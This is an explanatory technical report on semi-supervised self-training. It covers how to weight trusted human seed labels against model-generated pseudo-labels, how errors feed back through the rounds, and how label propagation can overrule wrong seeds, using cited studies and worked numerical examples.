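# Weighting trusted human labels against model-generated labels in self-training

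## Seed labels, self-labels and how a model's errors feed back

Self-training trains a machine-learning model with few human labels. People label a small set of examples. The model learns from them, labels a much larger set, trains on its own labels and repeats the process. This saves money because raw text, images and recordings are plentiful, while expert judgement is scarce. The risk is that the model's mistakes enter its training data along with its correct guesses, and nothing distinguishes the two. Practitioners therefore often give human labels more weight. But human labels contain mistakes too, so a sensible scheme also allows strong evidence to overturn them.

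Scudder's *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (1965) analysed a detector that learned from its own output instead of from a teacher, and showed that it never quite reaches the optimum but in practice does almost as well. Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) started from two clue words, "life" and "manufacturing", and had a program learn whether "plant" meant a living plant or a factory in 7,538 uses of the word.

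### One round of the loop

Suppose a model marks worked solutions to school mathematics problems as "sound" or "faulty". Examiners mark a first batch by hand. Their marks are the *seed labels*, which come from a trusted human source and deserve more trust than other labels, but may still be wrong. The model trains on this batch and then marks many solutions that no examiner has seen. Each of these marks is a *self-label*, which the literature usually calls a "pseudo-label". One pass of labelling and training is a *round*. In each round, the model that produces the labels is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*. They may be the same network at two different times, or two networks of different sizes. The student trains on the seed labels and self-labels together, then becomes the teacher for the next round.

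Such a model outputs a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. A solution that scores 0.7 for "sound" can be used in training with a *hard label*, plain "sound", which discards the 0.7, or with a *soft label*, which keeps the split of 0.7 to 0.3.

Most versions of the loop keep only some of the self-labels. According to *Self-Training*, a survey of the method by Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), a student that took all of them at once would perform exactly like its teacher. The usual filter is a confidence threshold, which is hard to set. A low threshold admits many wrong labels, while a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure based on only a few seeds. In the standard algorithm the survey describes, an item that passes the threshold leaves the unlabelled pool permanently, so its label stays fixed.

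With language models, agreement between repeated answers can stand in for confidence. He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, sample several chains of reasoning for each unlabelled question and compute

H = −(1/log K) Σ p_c log p_c,

where K is the number of samples and p_c is the share of them that end in answer c. H is 0 when all the samples agree, and the system keeps the majority answer only if H is low. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, 91.36% of the answers it kept were right. Nearly 9% of the answers that had passed as reliable were therefore wrong. (In this pilot the kept reasoning served as worked examples in prompts, without any retraining.)

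### How a wrong self-label gains confidence

A car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h. One of the solutions to be labeled averages the two speeds and gives the car's average speed as 45 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the car spends two hours on the way out and one on the way back. But the solution reads smoothly, and the teacher model gives it a 0.7 probability of being correct.

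If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, training on this item changes its raw score for "sound" in proportion to y − p, where p is the current probability and y the target. A soft label would set y equal to p, so the first step would change nothing. A hard label sets y to 1, so with p at 0.7 the difference is 0.3 and the score rises. By the next round, the solution's probability may reach 0.8. Other solutions that average two rates in the same careless way may also reach 0.8, including some that the threshold excluded the first time. Those solutions now pass the threshold, and training on each one raises the scores further.

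The choice between hard and soft labels matters because hardening a label commits the student to the teacher's guess, which helps if the guess is right and hurts if it is wrong. According to *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020), nothing pushes a model to change without hard labels and some regularization (a penalty on complicated fits), and hard labels gave better accuracy in its experiments. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, preferred soft labels for image classifiers. They use *confirmation bias* to mean that a model trains on its own wrong predictions, grows more confident in them, and then becomes harder to correct.

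NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, is an early case of a model's errors feeding back into its labels. This Carnegie Mellon program sorted phrases from web pages into categories around the clock, and it filed "Internet cookies" under baked goods. According to an account reposted by the blog Moral Machines (2010), it had processed the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it came across "I deleted my files", it classified files as baked goods too. Carnegie Mellon's *NELL*, a profile of the project, describes how the team spent a few minutes every two weeks correcting errors and then set the program running again. These corrections were also seed labels, supplied during self-training.

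*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) measures the effect in a language model. For five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its own answers. On 600 separate multiple-choice questions, its accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, while its confidence rose. Among the most confident fifth of its answers, which is where a confidence threshold selects from, the share of correct ones fell from 0.867 to 0.800.

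Some of this is avoidable. When a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient is zero, for much the same reason that the soft label above changed nothing. Sumit and colleagues departed from this ideal because their loop trained on every answer twice and cut off unlikely words during sampling. When they removed both practices, the model's outputs stopped sharpening, though they ran that check only once. Heavy fitting also did damage in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026). With 50 passes through the data between labelling rounds, the self-labels' F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell in one setting from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most dependable results.

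Early mistakes are the hardest to correct. *Training from a Better Start Point* (Wen, Pizarro and Williams, 2022) found that, on a toy problem with two interlocking classes of points, training corrected few wrong self-labels after the first 25 of 200 steps. The final accuracy of the self-labels was nearly the same with five, ten or twenty seed labels per class, but clearly lower with two. In larger systems, the gains typically stall after a few rounds. *Enhancing Self-Training Methods* (Radhakrishnan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to student models overfitting their teachers' errors.

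### Drift and systematic error

*Drift* happens when, over the rounds, what the model labels as correct moves away from what the people who gave the seed labels meant. It differs from growing confidence, which can happen without any label changing. For example, if each student model learns to accept solutions that wrongly average speeds, the label "sound" slowly comes to mean something like "tidy and fluent". *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) checked labels against reference answers and found that, on one task, the accuracy of labels the model produced directly fell from 87.1% to 54.9%. The problems also grew larger from round to round, so harder items probably explain part of that fall.

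Collecting more self-labels averages out random errors but not *systematic errors*, which recur on a whole kind of input. Language models make many systematic errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that in rough numerical estimation, the errors in two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 across four data sets. Errors from different models correlated less, at 0.37 to 0.60. On exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. A filter that keeps a self-label when repeated answers agree will let systematic errors through, because the repeated answers share them.

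Retraining a model on its own labels does not remove its errors. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) found that training the speech recogniser Whisper on its own transcripts of Swiss German gave no measurable improvement over training it on the original subtitles. The transcripts contained Whisper's own patterns of tense and vocabulary, and training reinforced them.

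Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, worked out the contrast exactly for linear regression with more features than examples, in a loop that uses the seeds for the first fit only. Let τ be the ratio of features to examples, minus one, and let s be the strength with which the true signal stands out in the data. In each round the noise that came in with the seed labels shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ. The systematic error after t rounds, as a fraction of the error of a model that has learned nothing, is

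(1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1))².

With s = 25 and twice as many features as examples, the inherited noise halves every round, while the systematic error grows from 0.15% at the start to 12% after ten rounds. Total error can therefore fall at first and rise later. The systematic error in this model is a gradual loss of the signal. This differs from misjudging one kind of solution, but adding more self-labels corrects neither problem.

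### Authority without immutability

Suppose that in the marking task the examiners supply 1,000 seed labels, of which 5% are wrong, and the model adds 9,000 self-labels, of which 20% are wrong. Solutions that carelessly average two rates make up a fifth of each set, and all of them are faulty. The examiners' errors are spread evenly over all the solutions, but the model mislabels 60% of the solutions that average rates and only 10% of the rest.

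| Kind of solution | Seeds right | Seeds wrong | Self-labels right | Self-labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages two rates | 190 | 10 | 720 | 1,080 |
| All others | 760 | 40 | 6,480 | 720 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 7,200 | 1,800 |

If every label counts once, the averaging solutions carry 1,090 wrong labels and 910 right ones. A student that can recognise this kind of solution but has no other information learns the majority label and marks them all "sound". Its error rate on them rises from 60% to 100%, although 95% of their seed labels were right. If each seed label counts three times, the totals become 1,290 right and 1,110 wrong, and the student learns the examiners' verdict instead.

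Counting a seed three times gives it *authority*, meaning weight against other labels. *Immutability* is a separate property, and a label has it if nothing can change the label. In the triple count, the ten wrong seeds have as much authority as the other 190, but the student still marks those ten solutions "faulty", against their labels. If the scheme had made the seeds immutable, the ten would stay "sound" regardless of the rest of the data. Labels with little authority can also be immutable, as in the standard algorithm in the survey by Amini and colleagues, which freezes every self-label that passes the threshold, whatever its weight.

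Yarowsky had already built a loop that did not freeze its labels. An example kept its label only while the probability of that label stayed above the threshold, and otherwise returned to the unlabelled pool. The seed words "life" and "manufacturing" were no longer at the top of the final ranking of clues for "plant", and with several seeds per sense, a misleading one could become evidence for the opposite sense. This worked as long as most of the seeds indicated the right sense. For the word "sake", which can mean benefit or the drink, starting from two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense, while seeds from dictionary definitions gave 95.8%. Some wrong clues still persisted, so he periodically widened the context and randomly varied the threshold to dislodge them.

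An error rate of 5% among seed labels is realistic, though perhaps a little low. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten well-known test sets, and *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found rates of 6% to 21% in existing datasets. In the 2024 study, when a language model contradicted the human label with more than 95% confidence, the human label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Error rates can be much higher on hard tasks. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited part of a benchmark for logical inference and found errors in 8.4% of the inference labels and 42.5% of the translations into formal logic. The same audit found no wrong formulas among 213 student exercises that instructors had validated with an automatic tool, so how much trust a seed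 label deserves depends a good deal on how people produced it.

Human labels may not be better on average than a model's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), hate-speech classifiers learned about as well from 3,800 labels by a large language model as from as many human labels. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that a language model beat trainee linguists and matched a senior researcher, on a task where agreement was too low to rely on anyone's labels. But the hate-speech labels came from an outside model, so the classifiers were not trained on their own errors. This suggests a better argument for the authority of seed labels than average accuracy, namely that their errors have a different origin from the model's. Even examiners who were wrong 20% of the time would provide information about averaged speeds that the model cannot get from its own labels,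 provided they did not share its blind spot.

### Where trust can enter

The most direct way to make each seed count for more is to apply a multiplier in the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. Seeds can also be given more influence in a graph that links similar items and spreads labels along the links. *Hard clamping* holds the seed labels fixed, while *soft clamping* pulls predictions towards them but allows the final labels to differ. Seeds can also govern which self-labels the student uses. Comparing the model's labels with the examiners' marks, on solutions the model has not trained on, would reveal its weakness on averaged rates, and the student could then skip or discount its self-labels on those problems.

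A second examiner can also review a seed label, and change it if necessary, when a confident model and independent evidence both contradict it. The last option is to correct the totals without changing individual labels. Suppose the examiners marked 5% of the 200 averaging solutions in the seed set "sound", and a model that wasn't trained on those solutions marks 60% of them "sound". The model's measured bias is 55 percentage points. If the model also marks 60% of the 1,800 solutions the examiners didn't mark "sound", subtracting the bias gives an estimate of 5%. The true figure is zero, and the remaining 5% is the examiners' own error.

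## Weighting the two kinds of label in the training loss

In training, a count like the triple count above becomes a multiplier on each seed label's loss. The loss grows as the model's probability for that label falls.

### From a per-label weight to a seed share

Take n seed labels and m self-labels. Give each seed label a weight of r and each self-label a weight of 1. Let A_seed be the average loss on the seed labels and A_self the average loss on the self-labels. The total is then

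rn × A_seed + m × A_self.

Dividing by rn + m does not change which model has the lowest loss, and it gives

L = w × A_seed + (1 − w) × A_self, where w = rn/(rn + m).

The multiplier r is the *per-label weight*, and w is the *seed share*, the seeds' fraction of the total weight. A seed share of w corresponds to a per-label weight of r = wm/((1 − w)n).

Many training programs pool all the labels without specifying a weight, which sets r to 1 and w to n/(n + m). With the examiners' 1,000 seeds and 9,000 self-labels, w is 0.1. If the model marked 99,000 solutions instead, w would drop to 0.01, although nobody had decided to trust the examiners less. Arazo and colleagues make the same point about image classifiers, that minimizing a pooled loss mostly means fitting the self-labels when seeds are scarce.

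### Fewer wrong labels, fewer effective labels

In the marking example, 5% of the seeds and 20% of the self-labels are wrong, so the average label error in a single round is 5% × w + 20% × (1 − w).

| Per-label weight r | Seed share w | Average label error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 0.1 | 18.5% | 10,000 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 3,600 |
| 36 | 0.8 | 8% | about 1,550 |

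The last column is the cost. The *effective sample size* is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here (rn + m)²/(r²n + m). It is the number of equally weighted labels whose average would fluctuate by chance as much as the weighted average does. With r = 9 this is 18,000²/90,000, or 3,600. With r = 36, chance fluctuations are about 2.5 times as large as under pooling, because the result depends mostly on 1,000 examples. (The formula assumes that labels err independently. Self-labels often don't, so 10,000 flatters pooling.)

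For a very simple task, estimating what share of all solutions are sound, the best compromise has an exact form. Suppose that the seeds are right on average, that the self-labels are off by a fixed bias b, and that single labels vary with variance σ². The expected squared error is smallest at

w = (b² + σ²/m) / (b² + σ²/m + σ²/n).

If the self-labels have no bias (b = 0), this reduces to n/(n + m), which is equivalent to pooling all the labels. With 1,000 seeds, 9,000 self-labels and σ² = 0.25, a bias of one percentage point raises the best w from 0.1 to 0.34, and a bias of five points raises it to 0.91. With 100 seeds and the same five-point bias, the best w is 0.50. The best seed share is therefore smaller when there are fewer seeds, even though each seed is just as trustworthy.

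When training a classifier, the average label error is only a rough guide to how well the student will do. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) randomly flipped labels in a set of reviews and trained three language models to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.7% for GPT-2, from 94.4% to 90.7% for Qwen2 and from 94.1% to 91.6% for Llama-2. With 40% wrong, Qwen2's accuracy dropped to 57.7%. If the self-labels' errors were random, cutting the label error from 18.5% to 8% might therefore raise accuracy by only a few percentage points.

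Systematic errors are different, because the student can learn them. On the solutions that average two rates, the right labels carry a total weight of 190r + 720 and the wrong ones 10r + 1,080. The right labels outweigh the wrong ones once r exceeds 2, which is a seed share of only 0.18. Raising r to 36 lowers the average label error much further, but a student that learns the verdict with more weight is already right on these solutions when r is just above 2.

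### Four earlier designs

Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, added a weight of this kind to expectation maximisation (EM). Their program first learns from the labelled documents which words are typical of each class. It then gives every unlabelled document a soft label, re-estimates the word frequencies from all the documents, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. In the weighted version, EM-λ, each word in an unlabelled document counts as λ of a word, with λ between 0 and 1. In this report's notation, r = 1/λ.

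The weight λ was needed because unlabelled data sometimes lowered accuracy. The task was to sort university web pages into four classes, with 2,500 unlabelled pages. With four labelled pages, plain EM raised accuracy from 40% to 55%. With 240, it lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%, and the unlabelled pages carried 91% of the weight. Choosing λ by testing on the labelled pages cut that share to 5%, so each labelled page counted about 200 times as much as an unlabelled one. Accuracy reached 82%, but the gain over ignoring the unlabelled pages was not statistically significant. With 40 labelled pages, the best setting relied heavily on the unlabelled ones, as the formula above would suggest.

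Nigam and colleagues attribute the harm to a poor fit between the model and the data. Plain EM fits one cluster of documents per class, and when most documents are unlabelled, the clusters follow patterns in vocabulary that may not match the intended classes. Changing the model can work better than changing the weight. For news stories about shipping, a score that balances missed stories against false alarms fell from 44.3 to 34.1 when they added unlabelled stories. When the model could use several clusters for stories on other topics, the score was 51.2 without unlabelled stories and 52.5 with them, so most of the gain came from the richer model.

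Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, let the weight change during training. The loss is A_seed + α × A_self, so the seed share w is 1/(1 + α). For the first 100 passes through the data, α is zero and the network learns only from seeds, because early self-labels are poor. α then rises steadily to 3 by pass 600, which lowers w to 0.25. An α that is too large disturbs learning even on the labelled data, and one that is too small wastes the unlabelled data. On handwritten digits with 600 seeds, adding self-labels cut the test error from 8.57% to 5.03%.

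Although an α of 3 gives the self-label average three times the weight of the seed average, each seed counts about 33 times as much as a self-label, because there are only 600 seeds and about 60,000 unlabelled digits. Lee also tuned some settings on 1,000 further labelled digits, so the method used more human labels than the 600 seeds.

Arazo and colleagues instead changed which examples go into each batch, the small set a neural network trains on at each step. With 500 seeds in the image collection CIFAR-10 and batches of 100, a random batch contains about one seed. They repeated the seeds so that every batch held at least k of them. On average this has the same effect on the loss as a larger r, but the network makes many ordinary-sized corrections towards the seeds rather than a few large ones.

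With 500 seeds, setting k to 16 cut the validation error from 52.44% to 35.08%. With mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, the same change cut it from 32.10% to 13.68%. With 4,000 seeds, the error fell only from 7.16% to 6.90%. The next tests used mixup and varied k. CIFAR-100 is a harder dataset with 100 classes.

| Seeds per batch of 100 | CIFAR-10, 500 seeds | CIFAR-10, 4,000 seeds | CIFAR-100, 4,000 seeds |
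|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.14% | 7.18% | 42.32% |
| 16 | 13.68% | 6.90% | 38.78% |
| 32 | 14.58% | 7.06% | 39.62% |
| 64 | 19.40% | 8.20% | 46.28% |

These seed labels are about as accurate as labels can be, so the average label error keeps falling as k rises, but the validation error does not keep falling. This is probably due in large part to a smaller effective sample size. With 500 seeds among 45,000 training images, going from 16 to 64 seeds per batch reduces the effective sample size from about 15,000 to about 1,200.

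To see whether confirmation bias had also fallen, they measured how certain the network was when it was wrong, using the distance of its wrong predictions from an even split across the classes. Mixup made the wrong predictions much less certain. Adding seeds to the batches lowered the certainty only slightly further, although it more than halved the error. The extra seeds therefore seem to have worked mainly by preventing wrong predictions, and less by reducing the certainty of those that remained. Using 16 seeds per batch was not always enough. With a different network and 500 seeds, the error was 29.50%, because the network failed to learn the seeds properly while it fitted wrong self-labels. Randomly switching off a tenth of its units during training reduced the error to 14.14%.

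The number of seeds in a batch and the seeds' share of the loss, w, can also be set separately. Radhakrishnan and colleagues let the user choose how many seeds go into each batch, but they average the loss on seeds and the loss on model-labeled examples separately and give each average a weight of 0.5. Changing the batch split then affects how noisy each training step is but leaves w at 0.5.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) dropped the rising weight. Its system labels an image after a slight change, such as a flip or a small shift, and trains the network to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. It uses the self-label only if the network's confidence in it is at least 0.95. Each batch has 64 seeds and 448 unlabelled images, and the loss is A_seed + A_self.

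The threshold still changes the seed share, because A_self averages over all 448 images and those below the threshold contribute zero. If a fraction q of them pass, w = 1/(1 + q). Few images pass early in training, so w starts close to 1 and falls towards 0.5 as the model's confidence grows. Sohn and colleagues suggest that this is why they did not need a schedule like Lee's. The per-label weight stays fixed throughout training, at 200 for 250 seeds and 50,000 unlabelled images.

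With those 250 seeds, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07% on CIFAR-10, against 49.78% for plain self-labelling in the same code. Most of that difference can't come from the weight. Sohn and colleagues call the pairing of slight and heavy distortion crucial. The automatic schedule also has a weakness, because it responds to confidence rather than accuracy. If a model grew more confident but no more accurate, like the one in Sumit and colleagues' trivia experiment, FixMatch's rule would steadily lower the seed share.

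### Re-tests on pretrained models

Lee's, Arazo's and Sohn's experiments mostly used networks with little or no pretraining. Today, people usually start with a model pretrained on millions of images or a large body of text, which can learn a good deal from just a few human-labelled examples. This makes training on human labels alone a much stronger baseline for self-training to beat.

Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, compared semi-supervised methods with training on the seeds alone, using two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They chose six data sets on which the pretrained features alone did poorly, tested two seed-set sizes for each, and tuned every method without extra labels. They adapted the models by training one of two kinds of small add-on module and leaving the rest frozen. FixMatch did worse on average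 than training on the seeds alone in all four combinations of model and module, by about 2 to 8 percentage points. SoftMatch, which gives less confident self-labels a lower weight instead of discarding them as FixMatch does, did better than training on the seeds alone with CLIP but worse with DINOv2.

Training the model on the seeds first did not fix this. On three data sets, Zhang and colleagues trained DINOv2 on the seeds and then continued with SoftMatch, whose loss includes both the seeds and the self-labels. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures, from 44.9% to 43.9% on retinal photographs and from 54.0% to 50.1% on judging distances in street scenes.

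Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, report much better results for FixMatch, also on a frozen pretrained model. On Food-101, a collection of photographs of dishes, with two seeds per class:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 61.64% |
| Plain self-labels added | 58.43% |
| FixMatch | 75.13% |

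With four seeds per class, even plain self-labels helped, raising accuracy from 73.92% to 77.78%.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different tasks. Zhang and colleagues avoided standard collections such as Food-101 because pretrained features already work well on them, so a model's first self-labels on Food-101 are likely to be good. The results within Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark fit this explanation. With CLIP and one type of module, FixMatch raised accuracy on everyday scenes from 66.8% to 72.8% with six seeds per class, but lowered it from 50.8% to 42.6% on a counting task with 20 seeds per class. On aerial photographs, it lowered accuracy from 59.5% to 47.6% with one seed per class and raised it from 72.1% to 77.4% with two. A method's usual settings can therefore help or hurt, depending on how good the first self-labels are.

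The best results in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark came from improving the self-labels. They trained CLIP and DINOv2 on the seeds, each with two types of module, and averaged the four models' votes on every unlabelled image. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then trained on these votes alone, so the seed share in the final stage was zero and the seeds affected the result only through the four models. Average accuracy was 60.5% to 61.5%, against 51.6% to 56.0% for labelled-only training. When a single model supplied the votes, the result ranged from 3 points worse than labelled-only training to 1 point better. This shows that a high seed share in the last step isn't necessary when several different models produce the labels, although it doesn't show that a positive w would have been worse.

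### What a single weight cannot do

A global weight applies equally to every self-label. In the marking example, r = 36 discounts the model's marks on averaged rates as much as its much better marks on everything else. If the student instead skipped only the 1,800 self-labels on averaged rates and counted each of the remaining 8,200 labels once, 770 of those would be wrong, an error of 9.4%. This is close to the 8% error with r = 36, and the effective sample size would be more than five times as large.

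One remedy is to weight each self-label by the model's confidence, as Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022) do in *CLS*, or to learn the weights using the seeds, which a later section covers. With two classes, the *CLS* rule gives a self-label a weight of 0.92 if the model is 99% confident and less than 0.01 if it is 55% confident, but the weight is the same when the prediction is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that weights are not enough, because all the self-labels still change the same small set of trainable parameters. They send high-, medium- and low-confidence self-labels to three separate modules. On Food-101 with two seeds per class, this reached 88.42%, against 87.73% for a single module with as many parameters, so the separation itself added less than a percentage point.

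Weighting also has little effect on kinds of problem that have no seeds. If the examiners had marked no solutions that average rates, raising r would make their marks on other problems count for more, but the 60% error on solutions that average rates would remain unless the student happened to generalise from those other problems.

When there are only a few seeds, a high weight can make their labels nearly impossible to override. Suppose the examiners marked one solution wrongly, and the model has labelled 20 very similar ones, 16 correctly and 4 with the same mistake. At r = 9, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones by 16 to 13, so a student that gives all 21 solutions the same verdict learns the correct one. At r = 36, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones by 40 to 16, and the student learns the examiners' mistake.

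A large network need not treat them alike, because it can memorise the seed. Lee's network fitted all 600 seeds with no training errors, even with no self-labels in the loss. Once a network gives a seed's label a probability near 1, the difference y − p is close to zero and stays small even when multiplied by 36. The seed has a noticeable effect on training again only if the network's prediction for that exact example gets worse. The network can therefore keep giving the memorised answer while the self-labels change its answers to similar problems.

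## Label propagation with seeds that may be overruled

A network that memorises a seed can keep its label without applying it to similar examples. Graph methods prevent this by explicitly linking similar examples, so that each example's label depends on the labels around it. They also make it possible to calculate when a seed's neighbours will overturn its label.

### A graph of similar examples

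Every example, human-labelled or not, becomes a node in the graph, and links (edges) join the similar ones. The *edge weight matrix* W lists the strength of each link, so W_ij is the weight of the link between examples i and j, or zero if there is none. If lists of numbers x_i and x_j describe the two examples, a common choice is

W_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ²).

This weight is 0.61 for examples σ apart and 0.01 for examples 3σ apart. A simpler rule links each example to its k nearest neighbours and gives every link a weight of 1.

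Zhu and Ghahramani introduced *label propagation* in 2002. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Graphs* (Zhu, 2005) describes the algorithm as two repeated steps. Each example takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values, and then every seed returns to its original label. In the following example, "sound" is +1, "faulty" is −1 and every unlabelled solution starts at 0. In a chain that runs from a "sound" seed through unlabelled solutions A and B to a "faulty" seed, A and B first become 0.5 and −0.5, then 0.25 and −0.25, and settle at 1/3 and −1/3. The signs give the labels, so A is "sound" and B is "faulty".

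The reset in the second step is called hard clamping. Zhu included it to keep the seeds as constant sources of labels. Without it, repeated averaging would usually pull all the values in a connected graph towards a single number. But clamping also holds a wrong seed fixed, so the seed passes on its error at every step.

### Letting the seeds move

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues, in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2003), replaced the reset with a compromise, now usually called *label spreading*. F is a table of scores with one row per example and one column per class. Y has the same layout and holds the initial labels, with a 1 in the labelled class of each seed and zeros everywhere else. The update is

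F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1 − α)Y,

where α lies between 0 and 1. S is the weight matrix after dividing each W_ij by √(D_i D_j), and D_i is the total weight of example i's links. At every step, an example takes a share α of its score from its neighbours and a share 1 − α from its initial label. The scores converge to

F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹Y,

where I is the identity matrix. Written out as a series, this is (1 − α)(Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …), so a label's influence shrinks by a factor of α with each link it crosses.

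The same F* minimises a cost with two terms:

Q(F) = ½ [Σ_ij W_ij ‖F_i/√D_i − F_j/√D_j‖² + ν Σ_i ‖F_i − Y_i‖²].

The first is the smoothness term, which grows when linked examples have different scores. The second is the fitting term, which grows when scores depart from the initial labels. Their balance fixes α at 1/(1 + ν). (Zhou and colleagues write μ instead of ν, but the next method uses μ for the opposite weight.)

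Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion* (2006), brought several of these algorithms together under one cost. Leaving out a small stabilising term with weight ε, it is

C = Σ_seeds (ŷ_i − y_i)² + (μ/2) Σ_ij W_ij (ŷ_i − ŷ_j)²,

where y_i is a seed's given label and ŷ_i is an example's final value. A large μ favours agreement between neighbours. As μ approaches zero, the first term dominates, the seeds return to their given labels, and the method becomes hard clamping.

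They give three reasons for letting the algorithm relabel seeds. First, some labels are wrong. Second, classes can overlap, so no clean boundary separates them. Third, a correct label can mislead if the seed lies in a region that mostly contains the other class, because keeping that label fixed spreads it to neighbours it doesn't fit. In this third case, relabelling may improve predictions for the neighbours while making the seed's own label wrong.

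### A seed with three neighbours

In their algorithm, a seed's new value is

ŷ_i = (Σ_j W_ij ŷ_j + y_i/μ) / (Σ_j W_ij + 1/μ + ε).

The given label therefore acts like one extra neighbour with a weight of 1/μ. For example, a solution that the examiners marked "sound" might have three neighbours of weight 1 whose values stay at −0.9. With ε set to 0, the neighbours contribute −2.7 in total and the label contributes 1/μ.

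| Weight of the given label, 1/μ | Seed's value | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.425 | faulty |
| 2.7 | 0 | undecided |
| 9 | 0.525 | sound |
| 99 | 0.944 | sound |

The neighbours' values would normally change too. If each neighbour also has links with a total weight of 9 to solutions fixed at −1, the seed's value becomes −0.46 at 1/μ = 1 and 0.54 at 1/μ = 9, but the tipping point is still 2.7.

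The change is a correction only if the examiner mislabelled the seed, and the formula has no term for that. Suppose the three neighbours are solutions that wrongly average the speeds over two equal distances. If the seed makes the same mistake and an examiner missed it, a 1/μ of 1 corrects the examiner's label. But if the car in the seed's problem drives for one hour at 30 km/h and one hour at 60 km/h, averaging the two speeds is right, and the same setting turns the examiner's correct label into a wrong one.

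The tipping point also depends on the number of neighbours. With thirty neighbours at −0.9 instead of three, 1/μ has to exceed 27 for the seed to keep its label. A fixed μ therefore gives seeds with many neighbours less protection. Thirty neighbours may be better evidence than three, unless they are near-copies of one another.

### What α means for a seed

Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.99 in all their experiments because they knew of no reliable way to tune it with so few labels. The widely used Python library scikit-learn sets it to 0.2 by default in its version, *LabelSpreading*. A label keeps 90% of its strength after ten links when α is 0.99, but only 4% after two links when α is 0.2.

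If all examples have the same total link weight, each final score is a weighted average of the initial labels, and a seed's own label has a weight of at least 1 − α. With α = 0.2, the seed's own label has a weight of at least 0.8 and all the others combined have at most 0.2, so no seed's label can change. The scikit-learn documentation describes the method as soft clamping, but at the default setting, seeds in such a graph keep their labels as they would under hard clamping.

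With α = 0.99, the seed's own label may have a weight of little more than 0.01. That can still be enough to keep the label, because unlabelled examples start at zero and add no opposing weight. If a share ρ of the surrounding examples are seeds with the opposite label, their combined weight is roughly αρ, and they overrule the seed only if αρ is greater than 1 − α. At α = 0.99, this takes about one opposing seed per hundred examples. Zhou and colleagues' test on handwritten digits used between 4 and 50 labels for 3,874 images, or 0.1% to 1.3%, so most seeds would probably have kept their labels even there. In Bengio and colleagues' cost function, however, only the small ε term pulls unlabelled examples towards zero, so their values can come close to −1 even when seeds are rare.

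An experiment by de Aquino Afonso and Berton (2020), in *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter*, shows that soft clamping may seldom correct a wrong seed. They used the 7,797 recordings of spoken letters in ISOLET, with labels on 1,040 of them, and deliberately made some of those labels wrong. The first two columns of results show how many seeds had the right label at the end, and the other two show accuracy on the unlabelled recordings.

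| Wrong seeds | Seeds, plain spreading | Seeds, with filter | Others, plain spreading | Others, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 80.8% | 94.0% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 40% | 60.2% | 87.6% | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| 60% | 40.0% | 78.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |

Plain label spreading could change any seed's label, but it corrected almost none of the wrong ones. The rough calculation above suggests this is likely because a wrong seed's own label outweighed the correct seeds around it. Seeds made up 13% of the recordings, and the filter used an α of 0.9. If plain spreading used the same α, a wrong seed's own label had a weight of at least 0.1. With 20% of seeds wrong, the correct seeds around it had a combined weight of about 0.9 × 0.13 × 0.8, or just under 0.1.

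### Checking a seed without its own label

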